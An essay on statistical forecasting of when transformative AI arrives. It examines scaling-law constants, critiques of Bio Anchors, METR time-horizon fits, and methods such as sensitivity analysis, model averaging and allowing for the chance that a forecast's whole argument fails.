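With 3.2 trillion tokens, the limit on training compute is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the refit's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and 9 × 10²³ FLOP at the original constants' ratio of 70. For very large runs, the refit's ratio ranges from 4 to 40, which changes the limit by a factor of ten. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that shifts the date when the limit is reached by about 20 months.

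The size of the stock matters more, because D is squared. A stock ten times larger raises the limit a hundredfold and delays reaching it by more than three years. Nostalgebraist's estimate dates from 2022, and developers have since trained on several times as much text, so the example shows how the error affects the forecast but not when data will run short. As the commenter noted, a developer short of data can also exceed the limit by using a larger model than the ratio recommends and paying for the extra compute, or by training on audio and video.

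### Growth rates as single numbers

To turn the compute requirement into a date, Cotra forecast the price of computation, algorithmic progress and how much developers would spend. Barnett objected that all three forecasts were point estimates. The final distribution, which had a median of about 2052, therefore did not include uncertainty in them, although Cotra had called them much more tentative than her distribution of compute requirements.

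Barnett also thought Cotra was too optimistic in assuming that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. One estimate of the halving time for the preceding decade was 3.5 years, and Barnett gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too early. Over 30 years, a halving time of 2.5 years makes computation cheaper by 3.6 orders of magnitude, while one of 3.5 years makes it cheaper by 2.6. That difference is as large as the effect of changing the data exponent from 0.8 to 1, and it grows with time.

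Barnett expected a corrected forecast to be both wider and later. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty thickens the early tail as well as the late one, so Barnett's criticism should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter added that specialised chips could make the price of computation fall faster for large training runs than for computation in general.

Cotra's 2022 update moved her own median to 2040, mostly for reasons other than the scaling law. Her most important reason was that automating AI research, which is easier than automating science as a whole, might be enough to transform the world. She also decided that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. That correction alone roughly cancels the tenfold increase from the new data exponent.

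### Which input was wrong?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares forecast growth rates with later data. It draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's framework to include AI's own contribution to AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch's data, Crox put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

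The table shows how much this matters over the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. It assumes constant growth from 2020, which Bio Anchors did not, so only the differences between the rows are informative.

| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cover twelve | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as expected | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
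| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 0.92 | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, with everything corrected | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress makes the forecast date about nine years earlier. Changing the data exponent from 0.8 to 1 makes it less than two years later in the first row of the table and one year later in the last. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's full model, the model's date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

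Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she chose a slower rate. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms instead improve fastest on hard tasks, where easy gains are still available, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task.

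Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, had criticised the model for using single values instead of distributions for core variables like algorithmic efficiency. Alexander thinks distributions might have led to a formal sensitivity analysis that identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Cotra had tested other assumptions by hand, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's typical estimate.

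A probability distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress would have helped only if it had been wide enough. Cotra also had a summary of older work on six kinds of algorithm, with halving times between 13 and 36 months. Threefold progress a year is a halving time of about 7.6 months, well below that range. Hernandez and Brown did report faster progress for some transformers and game-playing systems, which was some evidence for a wider distribution. But a forecaster who built a distribution from the main published estimates would have missed the actual rate.

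### Disagreement about the diagnosis

The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the serious error is in the compute requirement. Its author accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work when each is off by a factor of about two, since errors in different directions partly cancel. The combined error of five such guesses is typically less than a factor of five. But the method fails if one guess has no connection to the quantity it is supposed to measure. The post's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation despite having no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

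Alexander anticipates this objection and replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The critic answers that a method which produces absurd extremes gives little reason to trust its middle estimates. This is a fair point about any mixture, including one of scaling laws, because averaging protects against errors that differ between the components but not against a bad way of choosing them.

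The critic also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. A forecast based on training compute doesn't include it. A commenter replied that this doesn't undermine Bio Anchors, because test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people and so can't keep substituting for larger training runs.

Another possible source of error is the adjustment for how inefficient 2020 algorithms were compared with the brain. Cotra estimated a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on David Schneider-Joseph's observation that this estimate rested on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about algorithms in 2020. With so little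 evidence behind the estimate, Cotra's range may not be wide enough.

### Forecasts based on task length

Many current forecasts extrapolate time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead of using loss. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. These forecasts also have fitted constants, mainly the current horizon and its doubling time.

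The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The next table applies these doubling times to a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thought AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself, and the table's targets represent that range.

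| Doubling time | Years to three working weeks (120 hours) | Years to three working months (500 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 131 days | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 196 days | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The choice of period more than doubles the wait and adds more time than moving from the lower target to the higher one. Alexander cautions that the required horizon might be very different on METR's own scale.

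A growth rate fitted to a short period relies on few models, and METR measures each one imprecisely. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the latter came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Fitting to a long period averages out this noise but assumes that the rate never changed. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold since, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. An interval around either fitted rate would not account for that slowdown.

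### How METR's modelling choices move the horizon

The horizons themselves are the result of a fit. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fits

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much h depends on the analysis. The review followed the discovery that a penalty in the fitting program had made the curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models.

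The last two columns below convert each change into days of delay, using the shortest and longest doubling times.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Days at an 89-day doubling time | Days at 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the penalty | Up to 20% lower | 29 | 63 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | 55 | 122 |
| Allow for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, very uncertain | 46 | 101 |
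| Drop public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 66 | 144 |
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 89 | 196 |

The fitted curve can behave oddly near the edge of the data. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve became steeper, which lowered the estimated success rate on long tasks and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

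Errors in task length are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that can complete them. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this brought the horizon estimates from four different curves close together, between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

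METR's published intervals cover the choice of tasks but not these errors. The intervals are so wide that most of the alternative analyses still gave results inside them. The errors affect the doubling time less than the horizon. If the early-2024 horizons stayed the same and the early-2026 ones fell by 40%, an 89-day doubling time would become about 98 days, a small change compared with the gap between 89 and 196 days.

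METR also tested whether the slope β should vary between models. The standard analysis estimates β separately for each model. METR compared this with a single β shared by all models, leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared β predicted better, apparently because each model's data are too noisy to estimate its own β well.

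## When is it reasonable to take the law as given?

A forecaster can reasonably treat the constants as fixed when the forecast is only meant to show what follows if the law holds. If the forecast is meant to give a date that people can believe or act on, the forecaster has to include doubts about the law in the forecast's probabilities.

### A forecast that states its condition

When Sempere reviewed Barnett and Besiroglu's paper in April 2023, he expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether scaling laws continue to hold, but thought a forecast conditional on their continuing was "fine". He called the method elegant and recommended publishing the paper, but noticed how many free parameters the Hoffmann law has. A, B, α and β make four, E is in effect a fifth, and the shape of the formula is also a choice. This reminded him of the joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant,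 though he had no strong view on whether the law overfits past data.

Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed for TAI, and wanted Barnett and Besiroglu to say so more plainly, perhaps with a chart of every assumption. Besides the scaling law, the method assumes that judges weigh each piece of evidence in the right direction but too weakly. Sempere objected that judges who knew this could correct for it, and that real judges sometimes take evidence the wrong way. He also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly apart from a rare, obvious slip. That slip would push the judge's confidence far past the threshold, while the derivation requires it to stop near the threshold.

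"Scaling laws continue" could mean that the formula keeps its shape. The constants would still be uncertain, so the forecast would still need a distribution over them, though sampling uncertainty in the refit adds only about half an order of magnitude. The phrase could also mean that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published are exactly right, but that condition has already failed, because those constants don't properly fit the runs they came from. A better condition would be that loss keeps falling along the refitted curve, within its sampling error. Larger training runs could test this.

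### Checking the inputs

Fixed constants are easy to check because anyone with a calculator can put the five printed numbers into the frontier formula and see whether the answer matches. A simulation is harder to check. Convergence Analysis, for example, found that Epoch's notebook and interactive model gave different results.

A forecaster can keep most of this advantage while using a distribution. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argues that readers need at least each model's separate result and weight so they can judge whether the combined result makes sense. For a scaling-law forecast, that means reporting each set of constants, its weight and the compute requirement it implies.

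A forecaster can also reasonably fix the constants when other inputs account for most of the spread in the forecast. In the Direct Approach, other inputs do outweigh sampling uncertainty in the constants, but a forecaster has to put a distribution on the constants at least once to find this out. The choice also depends on which part of the forecast matters, because sampling the constants mostly affects the upper tail.

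### A distribution around the wrong formula

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn that a distribution can give false comfort. They call the world inside a simulation "model-land". There, the equations are exactly right, and the share of runs with a given outcome is its probability. In the real world, the equations are wrong by an unknown amount. Bayesian methods work well when the unknowns are numbers, such as the constants in a correct formula. If the formula itself is wrong, the unknown is a function, and they see no clear way to put a relevant probability distribution over functions.

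Thompson and Smith also distinguish weather-like tasks, where forecasters can compare hundreds of predictions with outcomes, from climate-like tasks, where they may get only one such comparison. Predicting the loss of the next training run is fairly weather-like, but predicting the date of TAI is climate-like. Thompson and Smith write that until the outcome of a climate-like task is known, we can rely only on expert judgement to decide whether a model is good enough for it.

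Part of their case relies on chaotic systems, where a slightly wrong equation eventually produces very wrong results. A power law isn't chaotic, since a 1% error in γ changes the distance to the target, measured in orders of magnitude, by about 1%. Their other points do apply to scaling laws but don't favour fixed constants, which come from the same formula and leave out even more uncertainty. A single number has the advantage of being an obvious simplification. An 80% range looks as if it accounts for everything, and readers of the interactive model would have to study its inputs to learn that every run assumes the Hoffmann law.

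### When readers forget the condition

Draper describes a case of readers ignoring a condition. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who forecast oil prices by running ten economic models under twelve scenarios. They called one scenario the reference, a "plausible median case", but warned readers not to treat it as a forecast. Under that scenario, the models' average price for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. According to an estimate Draper cites, governments and companies invested some $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

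Draper then made a forecast that the group could have made in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, weighted the ten models equally, and added a prediction error equal to a quarter of each forecast price. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. He counts this as an improvement because the forecast no longer ruled out the actual price of $13. But $13 was still below his 1st percentile of $14, and his mean had risen to $46, further from the actual price. Most of the added scenarios had higher prices than the reference, including two with averages of $82 and $121. The wider distribution would have encouraged more caution, but it depended on which scenarios the group had thought of.

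Conditions can be just as easy to miss in an AI forecast. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's charts included only the runs in which TAI arrives by 2100. Applied to the current page's forecast, that condition would raise the chance of TAI by 2050 from 85% to 93%.

### Published intervals and calculation errors

Forecasters may wrongly use a fixed number for a constant because its published interval is narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues' interval for the exponent a was about 50 times too narrow. Even a distribution copied from that interval would have been almost as overconfident as a fixed number, so forecasters also have to allow for errors in the published uncertainty.

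In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that the usual division between model and parameter uncertainty is too crude because it leaves out mistakes in calculation. They distinguish the calculation from the model it evaluates and the theory behind that model. In a scaling-law forecast, the theory might be that a model with low enough loss can do research, the model is the Hoffmann formula, and the calculation includes fitting the constants. The optimiser that stopped too early was a calculation error, and it went uncorrected in print for two years. Such errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results, largely because of rounding and transcription.

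### What a distribution can show

The compute requirement calculated from the average constants differs from the average requirement across possible constants. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.05 above or below its original value, which puts the requirement at 10^32.0 or 10^38.7 FLOP. The average exponent is 35.4, compared with 34.8 at the original β. The average in FLOP is 10^38.4, because practically all of it comes from the larger requirement. If β has a normal distribution, the average in FLOP isn't finite, since β can come arbitrarily close to zero. Forecasters should therefore report medians and other percentiles, which a few extreme draws can't dominate.

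A forecaster who keeps the constants fixed could add a correction of half an order of magnitude by hand. That would correct the centre of the forecast, but it wouldn't give the probability that the compute requirement lies beyond the point where growth in compute slows down.

A distribution also shows which measurement would help most. The formula alone shows how much an error in each input would change the forecast, but the value of measuring an input also depends on how large its error is likely to be. Barnett and Besiroglu thought experiments could reduce the uncertainty in their forecast by several orders of magnitude. To estimate k better, they proposed using their method to calculate the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the results with the compute it actually took.

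Under their distributions, uncertainty about k contributes 5.2 orders of magnitude, ten times as much as the refit's sampling uncertainty. Such tests therefore look far more useful than repeating Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. But if a forecaster gives the small-model studies the same weight as the refit, uncertainty about the constants contributes 5.1 orders of magnitude. Large, well-trained runs that determined γ would then be about as useful as learning k.

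### Does the Fermi paradox offer a parallel?

The best-known case for replacing fixed numbers with distributions comes from astronomy. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Using a best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which makes the lack of evidence puzzling.

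Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, explain the problem with a simplified example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is fixed at 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is

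e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average is 100 civilisations either way, but much of it comes from a few draws with very large products. The median draw gives about nine civilisations, and about a quarter give an expected number below one.

With distributions for the real factors, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median 0.32. Most of the effect came from the rate at which life begins on habitable planets, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone was 41%.

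Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the calculation and got a 48% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. It couldn't explain the difference from the original result even after examining the original code, which gives some support to the view that simulations are hard to check. Sandberg and colleagues had also described a second way to represent the origin of life, which gave Lumina 84%. When Lumina replaced every distribution with its median, one version gave about 2,000 civilisations and no chance that humanity is alone, while the other made it certain. Lumina also thought the range for the origin of life was implausibly wide. Two less extreme choices lowered the chance of being alone to 17% and 23%, but even at those figures an empty galaxy would be unsurprising.

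The parallel with the Direct Approach is weak in several ways:

- **The starting point was already uncertain.** Fixed factors in the Drake equation gave near certainty, so distributions could reverse the conclusion. Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation spanned about twenty orders of magnitude before anyone sampled the constants, and sampling them widened the range by about a fifth.
- **There is much more evidence about the constants.** Life on Earth is the only known example of life beginning, while the Hoffmann constants come from hundreds of training runs.
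- **The constants depend on one another.** Sandberg and colleagues mostly treated their factors as uncorrelated. In a second analysis, they took each factor at random from published estimates and recombined them, which gave a 30% chance of being alone. A forecaster can't recombine constants from different scaling studies in this way.

A forecast with a target in total loss is closer to the Drake equation, where fixed numbers make an open question look settled. If E is fixed at the refit's value of 1.82, a target of 1.80 nats is unreachable. But E has a standard error of 0.03, so if its error is roughly normal, there is about a 28% chance that E is below 1.80 and the target is reachable.

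### For a conditional claim: rival fits and sensitivity analysis

A forecaster who only wants to show what the Hoffmann law implies can fix the constants, as long as they all come from one named fit, preferably the refit rather than the original. Running several rival fits, as Convergence Analysis did, keeps each set of constants consistent and shows readers how much the results depend on the choice of fit. The results have no probabilities attached, so readers may take the middle one as the forecast. The oil case is a good reason not to call any one result the reference.

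Sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and reports how far the answer moves. For a scaling law, it is best to vary γ while holding the loss at a known point fixed. The forecaster can also work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that developers will have enough compute before growth in spending and algorithms stops. With Epoch AI's median limits, that happens at about 10^35.3 FLOP. If the curve starts from the refit's reducible loss of 0.74 nats at 10²⁰ FLOP and the target is 0.0044 nats, the conclusion holds when

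γ > log₁₀(0.74/0.0044)/15.3 ≈ 0.145

The refit's value of 0.178 is more than four standard errors above this threshold, so sampling uncertainty is very unlikely to change the conclusion. However, the value of about 0.1 from Porian and colleagues' small models would overturn it. Readers can therefore see which disagreement matters without assigning it a probability.

### For an all-things-considered date: model averaging

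A forecaster who wants a single overall distribution for the date has to assign those probabilities. Draper's method is to make a separate forecast with each plausible model and weight it by the probability of that model given the data:

p(outcome) = Σ p(model) × p(outcome given model)

The variance then splits into the average variance within the models and the variance between their central predictions. Using only the best-fitting model sets the second part to zero.

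Draper tested this on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. None of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F, and the forecast for the launch was 31°F. An earlier study had used one model to estimate the chance that a seal in a given joint would erode at that temperature, and got a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1. Draper compared six models. Five made almost identical predictions within the range of past temperatures, but at 31°F their mean estimates ran from 0.54 to 0.97. Averaging the models widened the interval to between 0.33 and 1. The launch still looked unacceptably dangerous, so the extra uncertainty didn't change the decision.

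Scaling laws have the same problem, because several curves can fit the existing runs but give different predictions far beyond them. Averaging is still uncommon in some fields where decisions depend on it. In *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) note that health economists' decision models rarely account formally for the choice between plausible structures.

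Thompson and Smith doubt that averaging gives real probabilities, because it isn't clear why a combination of imperfect models should resemble the truth. Draper partly agrees. He concedes that nobody can average over every possible model, and he knows of no way to decide how much probability to reserve for something nobody has thought of. An averaged date is therefore best understood as a forecaster's stated judgement, with weights that others can change. It still suits an overall forecast better than a date from one law, which gives every other law a weight of zero.

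### For a decision that turns on the tails: a chance that the argument fails

Some decisions, such as whether a government should prepare for TAI within the next year, depend on unlikely outcomes. Sampling the scaling-law constants does little to inform that decision, because it hardly changes the early part of the forecast. The larger risk is that the forecast's whole argument is wrong, for example because there is an easier route to TAI than imitating people.

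Ord and colleagues give that risk its own probability. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the outcome, then

P(X) = P(X given A)·P(A) + P(X given not A)·P(not A)

Their example is a study that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

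The next table applies the formula to TAI, assuming a 20% chance that the argument fails. The 85% and 9% come from Epoch AI's page, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | If the argument holds | If it fails | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2050 | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| No TAI by 2100 | 9% | 40% | 15% |
| TAI within a year | 0.1% | 3% | 0.7% |

The first probability changes by less than a tenth of its value, while the last rises nearly sevenfold. A forecaster can therefore often skip this step when only the median matters, but not when a decision depends on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

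The 20% has to come from judgement. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculation separately, then multiplying. If each has a 90% chance of being sound given that the others are, the whole argument has a 73% chance. A second argument with different assumptions helps, because the chance that both fail is lower than either one's chance of failing. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons partly serve this purpose. They don't use the Hoffmann law, but they also assume that a trend will continue. A forecaster who has already widened the ranges of the constants to cover other formulas should use a lower failure probability, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.
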